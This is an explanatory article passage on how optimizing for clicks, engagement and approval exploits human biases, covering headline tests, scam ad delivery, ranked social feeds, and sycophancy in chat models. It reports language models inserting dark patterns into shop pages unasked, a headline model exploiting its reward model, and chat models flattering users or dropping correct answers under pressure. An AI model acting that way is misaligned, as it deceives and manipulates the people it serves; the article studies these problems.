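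That last result shows that a common tactic doesn't necessarily work. Psychologists have good evidence that scarcity can make things more attractive. In a 1975 experiment that Deceptive Design describes, students found cookies more desirable when the jar held two than when it held ten. But a countdown may still fail to sell an insurance-like service to people who see little use for it. Some shops may run timers only because other shops do.

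The strongest tactics mostly withhold facts or make refusal harder, so their success is only partly evidence of biased judgment. In the experiments, raising the price of the service did not change how many people accepted it when dark patterns were present. Participants believed they would have to pay, although the researchers never charged them. This result helps address the concern that people in laboratory studies may be easy to steer only because a cent or two is at stake.

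### What headline tests select

Researchers can study selection more closely in headlines, because the results of thousands of headline tests are available. Upworthy, a US website founded to spread mostly good news, tested headlines on its readers from 2012 to 2015. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for each story, and the site tested the most promising.

The University of Giessen's *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* summarizes an analysis of 22,743 of these experiments. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. A positive word lowered it by about 1.0%, according to Digital Content Next's *Do negative headlines drive news traffic* (2023). These are relative changes. Readers clicked on an average headline 1.39% of the time, so one negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views. The Harvard T.H. Chan School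 of Public Health reports that the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for each story's topic, so it wasn't just due to sad stories being more interesting.

This fits negativity bias, the well-documented tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to equally important good news. Upworthy's editors could hardly have detected the effect in a single test. The experiments covered about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks, or roughly 54 clicks per headline. An extra negative word would add about one click, while chance would typically move the count by about seven in either direction. But a site that always keeps the headline with the most clicks will pick the more negative one slightly more often than if negativity had no effect on clicks. Over thousands of tests, its published headlines will be more negative on average as a result, even if nobody there has thought about negativity.

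A later paper, *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analyzed 43,932 Upworthy headlines for negative language and for words that draw attention to group identities. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, identity language alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%. The combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, so click tests would tend to favor headlines that use both.

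The archive shows which kinds of headlines the tests favored, but not how much Upworthy changed its headlines in response. Positive words were slightly more common than negative ones in the headlines its editors chose to test. Digital Content Next cautions that Upworthy was known for clickbait, so the results may not carry over to ordinary news sites. Clicks also don't show whether readers regretted clicking, since someone drawn in by a sad headline may be glad to have read the story. The Upworthy evidence therefore identifies a bias and a tactic that testing favors, but doesn't show that readers were harmed.

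### Ads that find the people who respond

An ordinary A/B test picks one version for everyone, whereas an advertising system learns whom to show each ad. In simplified form, it multiplies what an advertiser will pay for a click by the predicted chance that this person will click, and shows the ad with the highest result. Suppose one advertiser has a scam ad and another has an honest ad, both offer $1 per click, and the honest ad has a 1.5% chance of being clicked. For most people, the scam ad's chance is 0.5%, so the system shows them the honest ad. For someone who has clicked on similar scams before, the chance might be 4%. Showing that person the scam ad is worth 4 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for the honest ad, so the system shows the scam ad to the people most likely to fall for it.

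In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents describing this effect at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalization system tries to match ads to people's interests. Meta had also projected internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The company called that estimate rough and overly inclusive, and said the documents gave a selective view of its work against fraud.

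Some independent evidence suggests that delivery systems affect who sees such ads. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, collected more than 32,000 ads shown to 132 people over three months. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see problematic ads, which included scams and clickbait. For 22% of the problematic ads, the advertiser had chosen no specific audience, which suggests that Facebook's own system contributed to the pattern.

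Scammers design these ads, but the delivery system can match scams to susceptible people without anyone instructing it to. The harm is much clearer than with a gloomy headline, since people lose money to fraud. The specific bias is harder to identify, because a person may click on a false investment offer out of overconfidence, inexperience or desperation, and the system can match ads to people without distinguishing between these causes.

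### When a model writes the page

In all these cases, people wrote the pages, headlines and ads. Language models can now write them too, and they sometimes add dark patterns without being asked. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2025), Krauß, McGill and colleagues had 20 people use GPT-4, now an old model, to build parts of an imaginary online shop. The participants then asked for changes to serve a business goal, such as making a sale more likely, but didn't ask for anything deceptive. All 20 sites contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five, and the model gave no warnings. In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (2025), Chen and colleagues had four models generate 312 components for shopping sites and found dark patterns in more than a third.

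The most likely explanation is that the models are imitating the web pages and writing about web design they learned from, where fake urgency and preselected options are common. Shoppers never used the generated pages, so their reactions could not have shaped the designs. The models may be copying tactics that companies kept because they won tests, but in that case the optimization happened in those earlier tests. RLHF could also have strengthened the tendency if annotators liked such pages.

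*Clickbait? Sensational Headline Generation with Auto-tuned Reinforcement Learning* by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) is an early example of using people's responses to shape what a model writes. The researchers trained a scoring model to distinguish headlines that drew many reader comments from plain machine-written ones, then used its scores to reward a headline-writing model. When training relied too heavily on those scores, the headline model produced unnatural phrases that exploited weaknesses in the scoring model rather than in readers. After the researchers balanced the reward with imitation of human headlines, people judged 60.8% of the results sensational. Training can therefore produce clickbait, but this is not a case of unintended drift, because the researchers were aiming for sensational headlines.

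Meta has since used real clicks to train a language model that suggests new ad wordings to advertisers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, describes how they built a reward model from the past performance of Facebook ads and used it to tune the language model. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those given the tuned model got a 6.7% higher click-through rate on their ads than those given a model trained only to imitate good ads.

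That comparison separates the effect of optimization from that of imitation, which the studies of shop pages cannot do. Here the system also generates the variants itself. But the comparison does not show that the model learned to write clickbait, because clearer descriptions of useful products would also earn more clicks. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to compare the wording of the two models' ads and ask the people who clicked whether they got what they expected.

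## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Most large social media platforms choose which posts each person sees first mainly by predicting how that person will respond. Critics have long suspected that such feeds favor angry posts because those posts get responses. This suspicion combines three claims that need different evidence: that ranking shows people more hostile posts than they would otherwise see, that these posts change people's attitudes, and that the ranking system has learned to exploit a bias toward outrage.

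### How the ranking works

For each candidate post, a model trained on past behavior predicts the probability of every response the user might make, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of response $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The model learns the probabilities from data, while engineers usually choose the weights.

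X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the 2025 version assembles a feed. The system gathers about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't, and a model predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each post. A weighted sum of these predictions gives the post a score, which other multipliers then adjust. By default, a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score. X left out the weights it used, so the code shows which responses the system predicts but not which ones it rewards. In Twitter's 2023 system, according to a document released alongside the code, a reply counted as much as 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted as much as 150.

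X released newer code in August 2026, this time with weights, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report to moderators. The weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not counts of past actions, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the ranking without a very large weight.

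The weights used to rank posts by engagement can favor a divisive post. In Facebook's 2018 system, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction such as "angry" earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents.

| | A friend's hiking tips | An insult aimed at the other party |
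|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (1 point) | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of an angry reaction (5 points) | 0% | 4% |
| Chance of a comment (30 points) | 1% | 3% |
| Score | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| User's own rating, out of 5 | 4 | 2 |

The feed ranks the insult first, although the user would rate it much lower than the hiking tips. Most of the insult's lead comes from comments, so it would still score 0.95 to the hiking tips' 0.50 if anger earned no points. The hiking tips would then rank first only if a comment were worth less than 7.5 likes.

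The ranking formula doesn't refer to anger or politics. The model only has to learn that a user often comments on insults. Those comments could reflect a bias or a considered wish to answer people who are wrong. To tell which, researchers have to ask users what they want to see and compare the answers with what the ranking shows them.

### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed served as the baseline because it reflects people's own decisions about whom to follow.

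Participants saw the two sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile toward a political out-group, and how it made them feel about each side. The table shows the average difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one.

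| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Readers' feelings toward the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings toward their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

These differences are mostly modest. If partisanship ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations would make the average political tweet in the ranked feed more partisan than about 59% of those in the chronological feed. Anger stood out, especially in political tweets, where authors expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger and readers felt 0.37 more. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets.

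The audit is good evidence that ranking increased exposure to hostile posts, and some evidence that ranking had a downside by users' own standards. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, but the audit's participants wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without ranking. Participants may have understated how much they wanted the ranked tweets, since people may not like to admit that they enjoy conflict. The ranked feed also includes posts from strangers, which people might value less for reasons unrelated to anger.

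Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They took each person's roughly twenty tweets, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' feelings toward the two parties did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile but no more one-sided. The simulation is only a rough guide to what a real platform could do, because it chose from about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm.

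The result for stated preferences suggests that some people want to see their opponents attacked and say so when asked, so thoughtless clicking may not be the only way hostility gets into feeds. A feed that shows them such posts may be bad for politics without exploiting any bias.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalyzed the same data to see which accounts gained visibility. Right-leaning accounts gained most, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating their posts were, whether the accounts were verified, and whether Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had replied to or reposted them. Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. The gains for agitating posts are what one would expect from a model that had learned what people react to. Musk's prominence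 could have come from a company decision, so learning from users may not explain everything the audit found.

More recent evidence on exposure is consistent with this. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarizing content in X's ranked feed than in its feed of followed accounts. The estimate for toxic content is imprecise, with an error range of 14% to 70%. Left-leaning users saw 80% more toxic content in the ranked feed, while right-leaning users saw no significant difference.

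### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Internal documents can show why a company ranks posts as it does. In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would do more to encourage interaction among friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. The documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed show another motive, which was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

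The change succeeded on Facebook's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the site had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But when company data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had dropped.

Publishers and political parties soon noticed that divisive and negative posts did well. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that white people are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while posts about self-care and animals struggled. A Polish party estimated that the new algorithm had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from half to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's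 researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the algorithm, and a party that runs a negative campaign has a motive to blame Facebook. Still, the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. If these accounts are right, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one understates the effect of ranking, because posts written for the ranked feed also appear in the chronological one.

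Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook valued each emoji reaction at five likes, on the theory that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response. Facebook cut all reactions to four likes in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Facebook cut all reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, and that September it reduced the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

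Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the Post's framing and retold the story as one about engineers who had to decide how much weight to give several new signals. The criticism is fair because an angry reaction originally counted no more than a love reaction. Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week in 2020 compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have added only about 3% as many points as likes did, though their effect was concentrated on the posts that attracted them.

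After Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity did not change. If the weight on angry reactions had kept people engaged effectively, removing it should have reduced activity. Engineers had chosen the weight based on a theory, and it seems to have stayed in place for three years with little benefit to the company.

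Facebook's new system boosted posts that it predicted would be reshared in long chains. In tests, reducing this boost for civic and health topics limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not adopt it if it meant "a material tradeoff" with the interactions metric.

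The Facebook documents are strong evidence about what users saw and what incentives the ranking gave people who write posts. They are weaker evidence that the ranking exploited cognitive biases, because anger is sometimes justified. One employee pointed out that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

### Quick reactions and learned outrage

People may keep responding to posts they would rather not see because most responses in a feed take little thought. Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan argue in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. An algorithm trained on snap decisions therefore learns people's passing prejudices as if they were preferences.

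One study examined two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. The News Feed, where people scroll and react quickly, was less likely to show users posts by friends of another race or religion. The tool that suggests new friends, where people choose more carefully, had no detectable bias of this kind. The two tools differ in other ways, so speed may not fully explain the result. But this is one of the few findings about feeds that concern a bias psychologists had already established, favoritism toward one's own group.

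Milli and colleagues observe that ranking by stated preference reduced the tilt toward the user's own group in this research, but increased the share of posts from the user's own political side in their data. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. A feed that favors a user's own race may therefore be exploiting an automatic response, while one that favors the user's party may be closer to what the user would choose.

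The risk should be greater when a system counts behavior that people barely control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that the 2023 formula did not appear to use pauses while scrolling, and calls this good because people slow down to stare at trashy posts they would never share. By August 2026, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code gave a small positive weight to each second the model predicted a user would spend looking at a post.

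People also learn what to post from how others respond. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. In experiments with 240 people, the researchers controlled the feedback and again found that approval increased expressions of outrage. Users in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, were influenced less by feedback and more by how others in their network behaved.

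This is reinforcement learning in people, with likes as the reward. It doesn't require a ranking algorithm, because posts in a chronological feed can collect likes too. But if ranking shows outraged posts to more people, the users who write them will usually receive more approval and therefore more encouragement. The study is evidence that users learn to express outrage, but not that the algorithm learned to exploit it.

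In a later paper, which Milli and colleagues discuss, Brady and colleagues argue that people pay special attention to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group, probably because doing so was once useful. They argue that an algorithm that maximizes engagement will tend to supply more of this information, whether or not it is still useful. The Twitter audit fits this theory, but a proper test would have to show that people pay more attention to such posts than is good for them.

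### Do ranked feeds change attitudes?

Participants in the Twitter audit reported their feelings immediately after each tweet, and such feelings may fade within minutes. Most experiments on lasting effects measure affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party or, often, the gap between how people feel about the two parties. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

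The largest early test took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed (*Science*, 2023). The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a noticeably different mix of political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not change detectably over three months. Related studies that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarization.

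Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off was the wrong test of its effects, because people may already follow accounts it introduced to them and continue to see those accounts in a chronological feed. So in summer 2023 they randomly assigned X users, including some who had previously used the chronological feed, to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. The main sample had 4,965 people.

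Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who were switched were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% compared with 8.0%). Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no such effects. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

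This is a good reason not to treat the Meta result as proof that ranking has no political effect. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so the persistence of followed accounts is only a plausible explanation for the difference.

A change in attitudes is not enough to establish exploitation, because seeing more arguments from one side can persuade someone whose judgment is sound. In the experiment, X's ranked feed was about 20% more likely than the chronological feed to show conservative posts but only 3% more likely to show liberal ones, and it showed posts from news outlets 58% less often. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

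A more targeted experiment changed only the amount of hostile content. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in summer 2024; *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added extra flagged posts to others' feeds. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

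People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party afterward than a control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is roughly equal to three years of rising polarization in the United States, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be close to zero. While people were browsing, anger fell by about five points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about as much in the second, but there was no significant difference in emotions in the final survey.

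This experiment is the clearest evidence that hostile posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't measure how much of that hostility comes from X's ranking, because the control group also used the ranked feed.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last. They split 9,386 Facebook, X and Reddit users between a control group and five alternative feed rankings for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts showing compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added stories from reliable news outlets. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The ranking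 that demoted insults did not significantly worsen participants' experiences.

These experiments also bear on whether the algorithms learned to exploit outrage. If hostility were the most effective way to raise engagement, reducing it should lower engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In the study by Stray and colleagues, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Facebook had a similar experience with the angry reaction.

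Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A ranking system could therefore show people more hostility just by learning to promote politics. However, Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment in which toxic content did increase engagement, and the Twitter audit found that ranking showed people angrier political tweets. The evidence that ranking exploits outrage specifically is mixed, and much weaker than the evidence that ranking increases exposure to outrage.

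### When users lead and the algorithm follows

Studies of YouTube provide the strongest evidence that users' choices are more to blame than the algorithm. They found that viewers often reached politically extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, which suggests that these viewers were looking for such content. Many people had previously believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" toward extreme videos.

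*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used pairs of automated accounts to separate the recommender's influence from that of users' own choices. One bot replayed the videos a real person had watched. The other started with the same history, then stopped copying the person and chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between what the two bots watched estimates what the person's own choices added.

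On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real people had chosen. The difference was greatest for people who watched the most partisan content. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, although the homepage changed more slowly.

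This is strong evidence against the rabbit-hole claim, at least for the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. It is less informative about other kinds of exploitation. A recommender could keep someone watching moderate videos for two hours longer than they intended, and a measure of partisanship would not detect it. Earlier recommendations may also have partly shaped a viewer's tastes, as the experiment on X suggests.

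Twitter's ranking also mixed the two political sides more than users' own choices did. Efstratiou and colleagues measured how strongly participants' feeds divided along party lines, with zero meaning no division. The chronological feeds scored 0.15 and the ranked ones 0.06. The ranked feeds were also more hostile, so hostility on Twitter did not depend on isolating users from the other side, and greater exposure to that side may have caused some of it.

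Division can appear even without personalized ranking. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a simple simulated platform where language models played users who could post, repost and follow one another. The simulated users formed partisan groups, a small elite gained most of the influence, and the more polarized accounts received extra attention. The researchers tried six remedies, including chronological feeds and a ranking that favored posts with appeal across party lines. These brought only modest improvements and made some problems worse.

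Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the cause is a feedback loop in which users repost what provokes them, the reposts bring the author new followers, and those followers see more such posts. If so, a human tendency to react to provocative posts can divide a network even when no algorithm optimizes for it. But language models learn from text that includes posts written for real platforms with ranked feeds, so the simulated users' behavior may already reflect some of ranking's effects.

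The simulation also can't explain the main result of the Twitter audit. Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person at the same moment, with the same followed accounts, and the posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger.

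## Sycophancy in chat models

Training a chat model on people's reactions can change the content it writes, whereas a feed can only rank posts that people have already written. The best-studied example is sycophancy, in which the model affirms a user's view, or the user, beyond what the facts or sound judgment warrant. It might accept a wrong answer to a sum because the user suggested it, or assure someone who behaved badly in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong.

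People generally prefer to have their opinions and positive self-image confirmed, which would lead them to reward sycophantic answers. This bias is well established, and psychologists studied confirmation bias long before chatbots existed. It is harder to tell whether models become sycophantic because of training on human approval or because of the text they learn from.

### From raters' preferences to a model's answers

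Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model agree more with false beliefs. They start from the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training. RLHF looks for a new policy that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ without moving too far from the base policy. The ideal solution is

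$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes toward reward, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ that described annotators' consistency. Dividing by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. In effect, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, which grows quickly with the reward.

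Now let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. The share of agreeing answers changes by

$$P_\beta(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ is positive, agreement rises exactly when it correlates positively with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ across the base model's answers.

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, $\beta$ is 1, and agreeing answers earn one unit more reward than corrections. Optimization then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e \approx 2.72$, so the model agrees $0.3 \times 2.72 / (0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7)$, or about 54%, of the time. If corrections earn the extra unit instead, agreement falls to about 14%. The effect also depends on how often the base model agrees. With the same reward for agreement, a rate of 1% would rise to only 2.7%.

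A reward that favors correction on average can still increase agreement. Suppose corrections receive a reward of 0, while 95% of agreeing answers receive −1 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, receive 3. The average reward for agreeing is then −0.8. Light training ($\beta = 0.5$) reduces agreement from 30% to 26%, but stronger training ($\beta = 1$) raises it to 37%, because the exponential gives the few charming answers much more weight. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would wrongly conclude that further training would keep reducing agreement.

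In this account, optimization amplifies a bias already present in the reward. The bias comes from the reward model's training comparisons between an answer that agrees with the false belief and one that corrects it. For each such pair, let $p$ be the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer. The log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, are zero when people are evenly split. If the standard formula for reward models fits people's choices, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

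This condition differs slightly from agreement winning most comparisons, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. For example, people might prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreement would then win 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds would be 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, which average to −0.09, so the reward would tilt slightly toward correction.

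Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeing answer may feel kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows it is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and pick the answer that looks right. If shared misconceptions matter a lot, the preference for agreement should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. The researchers leave this as a conjecture, but it would apply to the thumbs-up button in a chat app.

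### How often the reward favors agreement

To see how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions with known answers. The user either suggested a wrong answer or responded to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

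On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user's mistake than to answers that corrected it. Human bias may not account for all of these cases, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer can't reliably reward it, whatever its raters preferred.

The researchers then separated the prompts by the direction of the tilt and kept the highest-scoring of $n$ answers to each (best-of-$n$ selection). As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Some match with the theory was likely, since the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to pick the answers. But they measured the tilt on answers from a different model, so it seems to depend on the prompt and the reward model rather than on one set of answers. A model trained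 with RL also agreed with users' mistakes more often than it had before RL.

The theory suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example where agreement rose to 54%, the penalty is exactly one unit, which brings agreement back to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not trained a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty did reduce sycophancy under best-of-$n$ selection. Any such penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model under enough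 pressure may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

The penalty also leaves the base model's own 30% in place, so it would do little about sycophancy that was there before RLHF.

### Does sycophancy start before anyone rates an answer?

Early studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from. In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user with stated beliefs, then asked for the models' opinions on a related question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2022 study found large models already tended to agree with the user after pretraining, when they had only learned to predict text, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

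A year later, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. This made human approval the most likely cause of sycophancy, but the training results were mixed. In one model, RL increased how often the model adjusted its feedback and factual answers to the user's views, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated a user's mistakes.

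Tests on other pretrained models had mixed results. In 2023, Wei, Huang and colleagues found sycophancy in the larger versions of Google's PaLM, and more of it after the models were trained to follow instructions. The same year, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through training. Their developers had released a copy of each model after every stage:

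- pretraining, which produces the base model
- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers
- preference training, which favors the better-rated of two answers
- for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, a last stage of RL on tasks with checkable answers

The researchers tested whether each copy gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered the user when giving advice. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

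The opinion test uses the biographies from 2022. The table shows how often each model took the user's side.

| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The 92% figure somewhat overstates the case. The opinion test offers two options, so a model that ignored the biography would match the user roughly half the time. By the end of fine-tuning, Tülu 3 had covered 83% of the distance from 50% to its later score. The largest late increase, OLMo 3's rise from 81.8% to 93.5%, came during RL on checkable tasks, which fits poorly with an explanation based on human approval.

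Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside each model associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. In two of the three models, fine-tuning data triggered it about as strongly on average as preference data, but there was much more fine-tuning data. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the data caused the behavior.

Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the conflicting studies. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion shifts it by more than the original answer's lead over the suggested one. Suppose a suggestion shifts two models by 1.5 units on a log-odds scale. A model whose original answer led by 1 unit will switch, but one whose answer led by 3 units will not. The second model looks more independent, although the suggestion had the same effect on both. Later training tends to make models more confident,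 so counting changed answers can hide how much users influence them.

The researchers measured the two quantities separately in 13 versions of open models and found two behaviors that developed differently. All the base models deferred to a claim placed in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. This deference may be reasonable, since in most text a person who names an answer has some reason for it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) mentions related work in which another open model, OLMo 2, began responding to suggested answers very early in pretraining, within the first few billion tokens (word fragments).

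In conversation, by contrast, the base models largely kept their answers when the user merely objected, without giving a reason or another answer. Every later version dropped its answers more often. When the objection named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

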